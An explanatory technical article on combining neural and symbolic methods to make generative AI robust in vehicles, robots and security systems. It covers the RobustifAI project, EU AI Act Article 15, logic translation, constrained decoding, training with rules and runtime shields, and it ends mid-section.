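# Combining neural and symbolic methods to make generative AI robust in human cyber-physical systems

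## Generative models in systems that act on the physical world

A human cyber-physical system joins computation, networks, physical processes and people. In an automated delivery van, for example, software reads the cameras and steers, a network links the van to a control room, and pedestrians, customers and a remote operator all affect what happens. Engineers now build foundation models into such systems. These are large neural networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks; the best known are the language models behind chatbots. They are flexible, but their mistakes are hard to predict, and in a vehicle or a robot a mistake can injure somebody. One proposed remedy is to pair the model with a symbolic method, which is software that computes with explicit, readable statements such as rules, logical formulas, plans or graphs. Researchers call the combination a neurosymbolic system.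 It is still an open question how much the pairing helps and against which failures.

The foundation model does different jobs in different systems. In the van, it might be a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs driving actions, or it might only turn the customer's note ("leave it behind the blue gate") into a place to stop. In a care-home service robot, a language model might break a spoken request such as "clear the table but leave the glasses" into steps, while a second model turns each step into arm movements. A security operations assistant reads alerts from a company's network, summarises them for an analyst and proposes a response, such as disconnecting one computer from the rest. This has physical consequences if that computer controls a pump or door locks.

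Generative AI must be most robust in systems that act on the physical world, according to TU Wien Informatics' *RobustifAI Launch!* (2025), because these systems have an immediate physical impact, are critical, must respond in real time and interact with people. A van at 30 kilometres an hour travels more than eight metres in a second, so a correct answer that arrives a second late may be useless, whereas someone who gets a wrong answer in a chat window can ask again.

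### Rules, conditions and data

One ordinary symbolic method is a navigation program that searches a graph of junctions and streets for the shortest route. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network and a symbolic method each do part of the work and exchange results. For example, a model might generate a plan to pass a parked lorry. If a rule checker detects that the plan involves crossing a solid line, the model has to generate a different one. Designers can arrange this exchange in many ways, and what they can guarantee about the result depends on which they choose.

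The checker needs something to check against. A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, for example "the van does not move while a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead". Engineers often write specifications in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators for time such as "always" (written **G**), "eventually" (**F**) and "until" (**U**). A first attempt at the crossing rule could be

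$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{pedestrian} \rightarrow (\text{stopped}\ \mathbf{U}\ \neg\,\text{pedestrian})\big)$$

In words, the rule is that at every moment, if a pedestrian is on the crossing, the van stays stopped until the crossing is clear. This rule has two faults. A moving van violates it the instant someone steps out, because braking takes time. The standard form of "until" also requires that the crossing eventually clear, so the van breaks the rule if the pedestrian never leaves. A usable version allows some seconds for braking and drops that requirement. Neither repair helps if the camera software misses the pedestrian, because the checker works only on the symbol, not on the street itself. *Symbol grounding* is the link between a symbol such as "pedestrian" and the sensor data that should make it true.

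*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it processes in use, as when a model trained on images of dry summer streets is used in snow. The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as city streets in daylight, without snow, at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. Distribution shift can occur even inside this domain. For example, a van may be operating under the stated conditions when it encounters a cargo bike of a shape that was absent from its training images.

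### The RobustifAI project

RobustifAI, a research project funded by the European Union's Horizon Europe programme, is based on the premise that generative AI should be proven first in human cyber-physical systems. It runs from June 2025 to May 2028, according to *Robustifying Generative AI through Human-Centric Integration of Neural and Symbolic Methods*, the project page of Masaryk University, a Czech partner. TU Wien Informatics puts the budget at 9.3 million euros and reports that three of the call's 131 proposals won funding. The consortium's eighteen members are seven universities (including the University of Liverpool), two research organisations, five small or medium-sized companies and four large companies. A topic text from the same call in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, links the growing need for robust AI to the rapid spread of generative systems.

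The project's CORDIS entry sets out three axes of research. One covers techniques to understand human needs, express them and embed them in the neural model. Another covers "principled methods for integrating neural models and symbolic techniques". A third covers ways for systems to adapt to changes in their surroundings and to differences between users. Siemens leads the work on applications, and its announcement, *New Horizon Europe project RobustifAI*, lists autonomous vehicles, service robots and cybersecurity as the test cases.

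The consortium also expects solutions for these demanding systems to carry over to other fields. This is uncertain, because many other uses of generative AI have nothing comparable to the written traffic code, which a rule checker can use.

By October 2026 the project had run for 16 of its 36 months, and its visible output was small. Masaryk University, one of eighteen partners, lists three publications, so the full count may well be higher. *Hidden-Layer Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Localization in Image Segmentation* (2026) is about finding the regions of an image that differ from the training data. *Keep it simple, or teach them logics* (2026) is about how laypeople perceive attack-defense trees, which are diagrams of how an attacker could break into a system and of the countermeasures. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS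 in 2025 and lists the RobustifAI grant in its acknowledgements. Judging by their titles, none of the three is a trial of a generative model in a working vehicle or robot.

### Technical, operational and user robustness

According to the project, generative AI lacks technical, operational and user robustness. CORDIS, TU Wien Informatics and Masaryk University all repeat these terms without defining them, so the definitions below are an interpretation rather than the project's own. They draw on the project's third axis, which lists environmental changes and user variations separately, and on the general literature about robustness.

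*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines AI robustness as the ability of a system to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. On this account, a robustness claim must specify the system or component, the behaviour that should hold, the conditions under which it should hold, and the criterion for passing. An example with invented numbers is "The van's detector finds at least 95% of pedestrians within 30 metres when image noise stays below a stated level." "The van is robust" does not qualify, because it leaves out the behaviour, conditions and criterion. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reduces the same idea to two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what? The three areas of RobustifAI make most sense as three answers to the second question.

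*Technical robustness* is robustness to degraded or manipulated signals and to faulty components when the situation and the request are ordinary. Suppose mud covers the lower third of the van's front camera. The van has driven this street a hundred times, but the model misclassifies the mud as clear road and steers over a kerb.

*Operational robustness* is robustness to changes in the surroundings or the task. For example, the van's camera is clean and every component works, but overnight the city has turned a familiar junction into a roundabout with a two-way cycle lane. The training data never contained this layout, and the van enters the roundabout on the wrong side.

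*User robustness* is robustness to differences between people and to changes in how one person behaves, speaks or relies on the system. For example, a resident of the care home tells the service robot to "lose the plates", meaning to clear them away. Although nothing is wrong with the microphone or the room, the robot misinterprets the phrase and drops the plates in the bin.

All three failures are hypothetical, and real ones will often fit more than one category. Fog, for example, is a condition of the surroundings, but it reaches the model as a blurred image. A test on artificially blurred images measures the technical side of the problem, but not whether the van detects that it has left its operational design domain and should stop.

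Researchers more commonly distinguish natural robustness, which concerns disturbances that arise by themselves, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to make a system fail. Both kinds of disturbance occur in each category of the other division. Mud on a lens is natural and a sticker designed to fool the detector is adversarial, but both affect the signal. An odd turn of phrase may also be innocent or a deliberate attempt to get round a restriction. These distinctions are useful in practice because, as Owotogbe and colleagues stress, evidence about one type of change does not carry over to the others. For example, a hybrid system that copes well with noisy images may still misunderstand its users.

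The symbolic part of a hybrid system is also more likely to prevent some of these failures than others. A rule against leaving the carriageway could stop the van at the kerb if an accurate map or a second sensor supplied the kerb's position. If the checker relied only on the muddy camera, it would approve the manoeuvre. At the rebuilt junction, rules based on an outdated map would contribute to the failure. A rule such as "never put crockery in the bin" would protect the plates, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

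### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Robustness is also a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, grades AI systems by risk and places its main technical obligations on providers of high-risk ones. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level" of all three and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, in particular those due to interaction with people or other systems. This requirement touches on all three of RobustifAI's areas.

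The same paragraph lets providers use technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A rule-based controller that takes over when the neural model fails would seem to qualify, although the article mentions neither rules nor logic. For systems that keep learning after release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. Paragraph 5 covers attacks that poison training data or pre-trained components, use inputs crafted to cause mistakes, or breach confidentiality. Poisoned components matter to anyone who builds a robot around another company's foundation model. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight separate requirements in the article and finds a broader range of AI-specific risks in it than in any other article it analysed. A provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide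 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Freshfields, stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement now have until 2 December 2027, and systems inside products already covered by EU safety legislation have until 2 August 2028.

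The position for robots is less clear than the dates suggest. Freshfields lists machinery among the products with the 2028 deadline. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a weaker source, reports that the political deal of May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from regulation under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and A&O Shearman confirms that the final law also amends the Machinery Regulation. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and how far Article 15 will directly bind makers of service robots may depend on how the law treats machinery. Road vehicles are a separate matter because Article 2(2) limits how the Act applies to products that have their own approval regime.

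Researchers mainly complain that a provider cannot tell from the text of Article 15 whether it has done enough to comply. Tamponi and colleagues call the provisions vague because they set general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. Suppose the van's detector finds 98% of pedestrians in dry weather and 93% in rain. Article 15 gives no criteria for deciding whether 93% is "appropriate", or whether rain was the right condition to test. The European technical report on the robustness of neural networks defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, this definition is impossible for a camera to meet, because no camera can maintain its performance in thick fog.

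Tamponi and colleagues accept part of the defence of this vagueness. The Act covers school grading as well as medical devices, so it could hardly set a noise level for cameras. It leaves such detail to harmonised standards, and under paragraph 2 the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The defence therefore depends on whether the standards will be specific enough, and there is little evidence yet. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the technical report was the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted. It gives only an overview of assessment methods for neural networks, so it doesn't cover the symbolic half of a hybrid. A more detailed document, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, was still in development when AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, referred to it in its *Robustness guideline*. Freshfields notes that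 the standards would not have been ready for the original deadline.

Meanwhile, researchers have tried to fill the gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates Article 15 into checks for an assessor. The assessor checks whether the provider stressed the system with extreme loads or edge cases, whether mechanisms exist to monitor changes in the data, and whether anyone deliberately injected faults in a production-like environment. These checks are concrete, but they only establish that a test took place and don't set a passing score. Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for principles and terms, adding standards for each domain, and maintaining a shared repository of tests that providers can extend.

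Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements from 74 publications that any framework for auditing robustness should meet, then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, on external components and supply-chain dependencies, which would cover a foundation model from an outside vendor. But agreement in a survey is weak evidence that a requirement works, and nobody has yet evaluated the set in a real audit.

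## How neural and symbolic parts are joined

Hybrid systems differ in when they use rules. In one, a rule checker inspects every action of the finished robot. In another, the rules only influence how the network learns, and the deployed product contains no rules. The word "neurosymbolic" covers both, and researchers disagree about how much else it covers.

### What counts as neurosymbolic

*(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, a report by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues on a July 2025 seminar with 34 participants, quotes the advisory firm Gartner's broad definition of neurosymbolic AI. The definition covers any combination of machine learning with symbolic systems such as knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. The participants could not agree on what counts as neurosymbolic. They asked whether the learning part must be a neural network, whether a large language model is neurosymbolic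 by itself, and whether one that looks up facts in a knowledge graph qualifies.

Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, define neurosymbolic AI very broadly. They extend computer scientist Henry Kautz's classification of six ways to combine neural and symbolic systems, and they include multi-agent systems and retrieval-augmented generation (a language model that fetches documents before it answers). One of their types is a neural network that calls a symbolic solver when it needs one. Their example is a warehouse robot that follows learned routes until it meets an unexpected obstacle, then calls a pathfinding algorithm. A chatbot that calls a calculator or a route planner has the same structure, so a language model with tools is neurosymbolic under this definition.

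De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, prefer a stricter sense, in which neural learning and logical reasoning form one principled whole. Their formal definition has two ingredients. A logic function $l(\varphi,\omega)$ is, in the simplest case, 1 if a situation $\omega$ satisfies the formula $\varphi$ and 0 if it does not, where a situation fixes every symbol as true or false. A belief function $b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)$ is the weight that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to that situation. Neurosymbolic inference multiplies the two and adds up the results:

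$$F_\theta(\varphi) = \sum_{\omega} l(\varphi,\omega)\; b_\theta(\varphi,\omega)$$

Suppose the delivery van's network gives a probability of 0.9 to "pedestrian ahead" and, independently, 0.8 to "brake". The rule is that the van brakes if a pedestrian is ahead. Of the four possible situations, only "pedestrian, no braking" violates the rule, and it has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.82, the sum of the probabilities of the other three situations. The general version has an integral in place of this sum.

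This definition is precise enough to calculate with, but it seems to leave out a language model that writes a formula and passes it to a separate solver, since neither program adds up beliefs in this way. The broad definition includes that system but conveys very little about any system it covers. An engineer cannot use either definition to choose a design. Hitzler and colleagues checked six earlier categorisations for five things a proper theory should provide, including predictions and design advice, and found no more than three in any of them.

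The five designs below all count in the broad sense.

| Design | Neural part | Symbolic part | What passes between them | Intended benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into logic | Turns a sentence into a formula | Computes a plan that satisfies it | The formula | One formula for many wordings; a fresh plan when the map changes |
| Constrained generation | Gives each next option a probability | Strikes out forbidden options | The list of allowed options, at every step | New restrictions without retraining |
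| Rules as a training signal | Learns | Scores the outputs against the rules | A number, during training only | Sensible behaviour where examples are scarce |
| Symbols from sensor data | Detects objects and relations | Applies rules to them | A scene graph, ideally with probabilities | Known rules for unfamiliar scenes |
| Offline drafting | Drafts rules, tests or world models | Checks the drafts | Drafts in one direction, errors and counterexamples in the other | Checked rules for a new town or household |

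### Translating an instruction into logic

A resident tells the care-home robot, "Bring the water, but stay out of the kitchen while someone is cooking." In this design, a language model translates the sentence into a temporal-logic formula, and a planner works out how to satisfy it. The first half of the request is easy to translate. If *water* means that the robot has delivered the water, the formula is $\mathbf{F}\,\text{water}$, which means that the water eventually arrives.

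The second half has at least two readings. One is that the robot must leave when cooking starts:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\text{cooking} \wedge \text{kitchen}) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 10}\,\neg\text{kitchen}\big)$$

Here *kitchen* means that the robot is in the kitchen, and $\mathbf{F}_{\le 10}$ means "within ten seconds". The other reading is that the robot must not enter during cooking:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\text{cooking} \wedge \neg\text{kitchen}) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{kitchen}\big)$$

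The operator $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next moment", so a robot that is outside while someone cooks must still be outside one moment later.

Neither formula implies the other. If the robot is filling a glass at the sink when somebody lights the stove, and it stays for another minute, it violates the first formula but not the second, because it did not enter during cooking. If it enters while somebody is cooking and leaves with a bottle five seconds later, it violates only the second. The resident probably wants both, although the sentence gives no ten-second deadline.

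A more literal translation, $\mathbf{G}(\text{cooking} \rightarrow \neg\text{kitchen})$, is worse than either. A robot already in the kitchen violates it as soon as cooking starts. Since the robot does not control the cook, it can guarantee the formula only by never entering the kitchen, so no plan exists if the water is there.

The planner uses the formula, a map and a model of the robot's movements to compute a controller, which chooses each movement so that every possible run satisfies the formula. If no such controller exists, the planner reports this. Under the no-entry rule, for example, it cannot guarantee that the robot will deliver the water unless the designer adds the assumption that cooking eventually ends. A language model asked directly for a plan might well produce one anyway. The design should also handle some variation in users and surroundings. The request "keep clear of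 the kitchen when there's something on the stove" should produce the same formula, and when someone moves the furniture, the planner can compute a new route from the old one.

All this depends on correct translation. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) measured how often translators produced a formula logically equivalent to the intended one. The first test has 678 instructions about numbered places and objects, the second has 1,992 sentences whose formulas have structures absent from the training data, and the third has 599 commands for a mine-inspection rover.

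| Translator | Places and objects | New formula shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (cloud, one run) | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (cloud, one run) | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' classifier (local) | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (local) | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

Even the best model got about one formula in four wrong when the formula's shape was new. The 97% on the rover commands comes from a narrow setting with 36 fixed symbols and eleven families of patterns. Another language model had paraphrased those commands, so the result is only indirect evidence about how real operators talk. Schön and colleagues list building a large collection of human-written instructions among the tasks that remain.

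Their own translator generates no text. It is a small classifier that answers fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and a program assembles the formula from the answers. On a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, this takes about a second. For nested formulas, a variant picks the symbols level by level, which takes about seven seconds. Every output is a well-formed formula, but a formula can be well-formed and wrong, and the classifier can only be right if its questions cover the intended meaning:

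$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{covered}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{covered})$$

In the first test, the questions covered 674 of the 678 formulas, or 99.4%. Since accuracy was 80.0%, nearly all the errors came from wrong answers rather than missing questions. Missing questions could easily cause a larger share of the errors in a care home. For example, if the questions covered only places to visit or avoid, the cooking rule would become "never enter the kitchen".

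In the test reported in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), automatic checks missed most of the wrong formulas. Of the outputs, 93.7% were well-formed, and 86.2% also passed checks that the formula was satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning. So at least 58 of every 100 formulas passed all the checks and were wrong. The strongest language model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five worked examples, matched the intended meaning 15.4% of the time. The gap between passing the checks and being correct is a more lasting result than these scores, which are not comparable with the table because that model is now old and the sentences needed more context than those in the other tests.

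High scores can also mislead when a benchmark leaves out a step. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) reports near-perfect performance on the benchmarks then in use, but notes that they tested only the logical structure, not whether a translator could connect "the kitchen" to the right symbol in a new building. Its own benchmark scores this step separately.

An earlier proposal, *Neurosymbolic AI for Enhancing Instructability in Generative AI* (Sheth, Pallagani and Roy, 2024), reverses the order of work. A symbolic planner first splits a request into subtasks, and a neural parser then turns each subtask into a concrete action. In the paper's example, a ten-day cherry-blossom tour of Japan, one of the parser's actions is to get tickets for the Gion Matsuri parade in Kyoto on 4 April. Gion Matsuri takes place in July, but the action has the right form and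 fits the plan, so rules would catch the mistake only if the system also had a calendar of festivals.

### Removing forbidden options during generation

A language model produces its output in small pieces called tokens. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and picks one. In constrained generation, a symbolic program removes the tokens that would break a rule, and the model picks from the rest.

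Say the van is behind a parked lorry and the model gives 0.6 to "overtake", 0.3 to "wait" and 0.1 to "reverse". The road has a solid line, so the program removes "overtake". The remaining probabilities add up to 0.4, and dividing by that sum gives 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 for waiting and 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 for reversing. *AdapTrack* (2025) writes the general rule as

$$P_{\text{con}}(s_i \mid s_{<i}) = \frac{P(s_i \mid s_{<i})}{\sum_{t \in C(s_{<i})} P(t \mid s_{<i})}$$

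for every allowed option $s_i$, where $s_{<i}$ is the output so far and $C(s_{<i})$ is the set of options still allowed.

It is tempting to read 0.75 as the probability of waiting given that the whole plan obeys the rules, but it is a different quantity. The program only checks that some valid plan can still follow, and ignores how likely the model is to find one. Suppose that after "wait" only 10% of the model's continuations are valid, because the lorry stays put and the model usually ends up crossing the line anyway. After "reverse", 90% are valid, because the van can turn into a side street. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct weighting. If $h$ is the chance of a valid finish from a given point, then

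$$P(v \mid s_{<i}, \text{valid}) = P(v \mid s_{<i}) \cdot \frac{h(s_{<i}v)}{h(s_{<i})}$$

Waiting now has weight 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and reversing has weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dividing by the total of 0.12 gives probabilities of 0.25 for waiting and 0.75 for reversing, whereas step-by-step removal gave 0.75 for waiting and 0.25 for reversing. With step-by-step removal, the van usually waits, and the rules then force the model into continuations to which it assigned low probability, so the finished plan is legal but may be poor.

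*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. A valid string is either 00000 or a 1 followed by any four binary digits, which makes 17 valid strings, and the model considers all strings equally likely. Each valid string should therefore have a probability of 1/17. But removing invalid digits at each step gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all strings start with 0 and the rules then allow only one ending.

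The simplest exact method is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid result. But as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes, the number of attempts needed can't be known in advance. The van would need eight or nine on average, and a moving vehicle may not have time for them. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small add-on that estimates the chance that the finished output will be valid, using information the rule program already keeps. It learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per rule set. By a standard measure of distance, its results were on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than those of plain removal, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. The tests used database queries and formulas about bits, so it is unknown whether the gain carries over to robot plans.

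*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) samples exactly under rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. The method is for diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text in parallel. The sampling is exact only with respect to the model's simplified predictions, which treat the positions as independent.

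This method suits changing surroundings because an engineer can add a restriction, such as a street closed for a market, without retraining the model. A list of forbidden rooms could also differ for each resident. However, the method works only on the text of a plan. The plan "drive to the gate" is still valid text when a child runs out, so some systems also block physical actions at run time.

### Rules and checkers as a training signal

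Instead of correcting the output, designers can make the network learn the rules. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network is, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. *Semantic loss*, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a penalty that grows as the network's outputs become less likely to satisfy a formula:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} - \lambda \log F_\theta(\varphi)$$

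As in De Smet and De Raedt's definition, $F_\theta(\varphi)$ is the probability that the rule holds. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the rule counts compared with the labelled data. In the braking example the rule held with probability 0.82, so the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If training raises the probability of braking from 0.8 to 0.99, the penalty falls to 0.009.

The network can also reduce the penalty by lowering its probability for "pedestrian" from 0.9 to 0.1. If braking stays at 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.02. The rule is now almost always satisfied because the network rarely classifies anything as a pedestrian. Labelled pictures of pedestrians should prevent this, but where labels are scarce, this is one way a symbol can come to mean something its designer did not intend.

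The choice of logic also changes what the network learns. Some systems use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version, the truth of "if pedestrian, then brake" is $\min(1,\,1 - p + b)$, where $p$ is the value for the pedestrian and $b$ the value for braking. If the network gives 0.5 to both, the rule counts as completely true and the penalty disappears. The probabilistic version gives 0.75 for the same outputs, so a penalty remains. De Smet and De Raedt give the example of a rule that happiness requires coffee or a publication. In fuzzy logic, values of 0.5 for each are enough for complete happiness, whereas ordinary true-or-false logic requires at least one of them to be true.

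A formal checker can also supply the training signal directly. The model writes a plan, the checker compares it with the specification, and the training program rewards plans that pass. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards to make similar plans more likely. *GrammarRL* (2026) combines this with constrained generation. The rules remove invalid tokens as the model writes, the reward depends on the whole sequence, and a further term keeps the model close to its original version. Because the restrictions also apply during training, the model may learn which allowed first steps lead to bad endings, which step-by-step removal alone cannot detect.

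A third method puts the rules into the network before training begins. At a seminar in Japan in March 2026, Mark Santolucito presented a procedure that extracts temporal rules from recordings of a system's behaviour and builds a small state machine from them. The neural network starts as an exact encoding of that machine, and ordinary training then improves its performance. According to the seminar report, *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), he claimed that the training preserves the symbolic structure.

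After training with a semantic loss or a checker's reward, the network runs without any rule program, so the rules add no delay, but nothing enforces them. Hitzler and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system deciding whether to stop. A safety rule in the loss function makes a correct decision more likely, whereas a final reasoning layer that enforces the rule would guarantee it. Trained-in rules are also hard to change. If a city alters its traffic code or a resident has unusual wishes, somebody has to retrain the network.

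### Turning sensor data into symbols

In this design, a neural network does the symbol grounding. It detects objects and their relations and records them in a scene graph, where each node is an object and each link is a relation. The van's graph might have an "is on" link from a person to a crossing. A logic program then applies the traffic rules to the graph.

The hope is that known rules will work in scenes the network was never trained on. A person pushing a piano across the street is unusual, but if the network detects a person on a crossing, the ordinary rule applies. If it classifies the person and the piano together as a "vehicle", the system won't apply that rule.

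The system's behavior depends heavily on how the interface passes the network's uncertainty to the logic program. Suppose the network gives 0.7 to "the person is on the crossing". If the interface only passes on relations above 0.8, the logic program receives no person on the crossing and correctly concludes from that input that the van may drive on. With a threshold of 0.3, the van would stop for shadows that the network mistakes for people. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, therefore want the interface to carry more than a label. For a pedestrian, it should include the evidence, the place and time for which the detection is valid, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions in which the detector is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, the output should be "unknown" rather than a guess.

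Information can also flow back from the logic to the network. In an example from Bougzime and colleagues, the network detects a stop sign in the middle of a motorway, the logic program flags this as implausible, and the network processes the image again. The exchange repeats until their outputs agree or it reaches a round limit. This would remove many false detections, but a motorway with roadworks may have a real temporary stop sign. A rule based on normal roads would then push the network towards rejecting a correct detection in just the kind of changed surroundings that the hybrid is supposed to handle.

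Xi Zheng presented a drone system of this kind at the Japanese seminar. It builds a symbolic model of the ground from the drone's perception, and a reasoning engine decides whether a site is safe to land on. A language model generated the safety rules, and people reviewed and refined them. According to the seminar report, the system was safer and easier to interpret than the best purely neural approaches, though this is the developer's own account.

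### Drafting rules and tests offline

Engineers can also use the foundation model only during design and keep it out of the finished product. The model drafts a rule, a test or a description of the surroundings, and an independent tool checks the draft. If the check fails, the tool returns an error or a counterexample and the model revises the draft. Zheng and colleagues call this *propose-verify-refine*. The checking tool may be a solver that looks for contradictions, a model checker that explores all the states of a system, or a program that tests whether two formulas are equivalent.

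TARGET and SAFE both join neural and symbolic parts to write driving tests. TARGET tests whether a vehicle obeys the traffic code. A language model translates each rule into a small, strictly defined language, a checker validates the result, and a search program finds a suitable stretch of road in a simulator and fills in the details. SAFE tests whether a vehicle copes with situations in which real drivers crashed. It extracts who was involved and what led to the crash from accident reports, including their hand-drawn sketches of the road, and another program then rebuilds the crash in simulation.

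The seminar report describes the same division of labour in software security. In SAILOR and PAGENT, the language model suggests how an attacker might exploit a piece of code, and analysis tools establish whether the attack works. The report calls the model's suggestions opinions and the tools' results facts.

The check is especially strong in this security case because an attack either works or fails. Household rules are harder to check. A solver can show that the cooking rule contradicts another rule, such as "recharge in the kitchen at seven every evening", but not that the resident meant "leave" rather than "do not enter". Someone has to ask her, preferably in plain language, since few people can read the formula.

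Offline, a check can take hours, whereas a moving van would have to finish it in milliseconds. For a new town, the model could draft rules from the local traffic code, and engineers could test them before the first delivery. But the system can only handle changes that someone expected. There is still little research on such uses. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) maps out possible roles for foundation models, from the first list of requirements to later updates. It finds that most existing work has tried only language models, although cyber-physical systems also produce images, sound and sensor readings.

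### The Foundation Model Assurance Stack

Zheng and thirteen co-authors combine several of these designs in the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, published in October 2026. The stack grew out of the seminar in Japan. It is a research agenda rather than a finished system, and they report no trial of the whole stack.

They start from the premise that nobody can prove a large foundation model correct. It is too big and unpredictable, and for most of its tasks nobody can define "correct". A good benchmark score cannot replace a proof, because a series of decisions that each looked reasonable can still make a vehicle crash. They conclude that engineers should treat the model as an assistant and stop trying to make it the trusted core of the system. They also want something other than the model to check its output wherever people can state formally what counts as correct.

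The Stack has three pillars:

- **Construction.** Foundation models help to build scene graphs, interfaces and plans, but do not control the machine directly. Each component comes with a contract that lists what it assumes and what it should deliver. The van's detector, for instance, might assume daylight and a clean lens.
- **Testing.** Engineers check the behaviour of the whole system against its specifications, with models drafting scenarios as in TARGET and SAFE. The tests also show at what level of uncertainty the system starts to fail.
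- **Verification.** Formal tools prove properties of the parts that are small and explicit enough, such as the contracts and the conversions between one representation and another.

A layer beneath the pillars works while the machine is running. It lets a capable learned controller drive as long as a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. If they fail, the layer blocks the action or hands over to a simpler controller with proven properties, which might only be able to brake. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, since even a very good learned controller may drive only while the conditions hold.

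This layer is somewhat at odds with the first pillar, because a vision-language-action model controls the machine directly. Such a model could only enter the Stack as the supervised controller, and the other parts would have less to inspect because it need not produce a scene graph between image and action.

The argument is strongest when a tool can check the model's output completely. If a model translates a program and an equivalence checker confirms the result, the model's unreliability no longer matters. The argument is weaker for perception, where a foundation model helps to build the scene graph that the planner, the monitor and the proofs all rely on. If the model leaves a pedestrian out of the graph, all three will miss the pedestrian even if their logic is correct. Safety then depends on the model, even if the system's diagram shows a different component as the trusted core.

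Zheng and colleagues list this problem as one of four open challenges. The others are turning vague human wishes into specifications, combining different kinds of evidence into a claim about the whole system, and keeping that claim valid after updates. They also warn that a threshold found by testing is not a guarantee. They therefore recommend that research begin with tasks that have a clear independent check and leave the verification of general-purpose models until much later.

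## What formal proofs guarantee, and under which assumptions

Engineers can often describe how a vehicle moves and what it must avoid, even without a proof that its large driving model is correct. A program can use that description to calculate the risk of every action in advance, and a *shield* then blocks actions whose risk is too high. The proof is about the list of permitted actions, so it holds whichever of them the driving model picks.

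Shields entered machine learning through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a program has to try new actions to gather information. In a vehicle, some of those actions would cause crashes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing a shield from a temporal-logic specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to uncertain surroundings, where the shield limits the probability of a violation.

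### Calculating the risk of an action

The calculation needs a world model, usually a *Markov decision process*. This is a list of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The designer adds a safety property, such as "never hit the lorry", a number of steps $h$ to look ahead, and a threshold $\epsilon$ for the highest acceptable risk of one action. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of an action as the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

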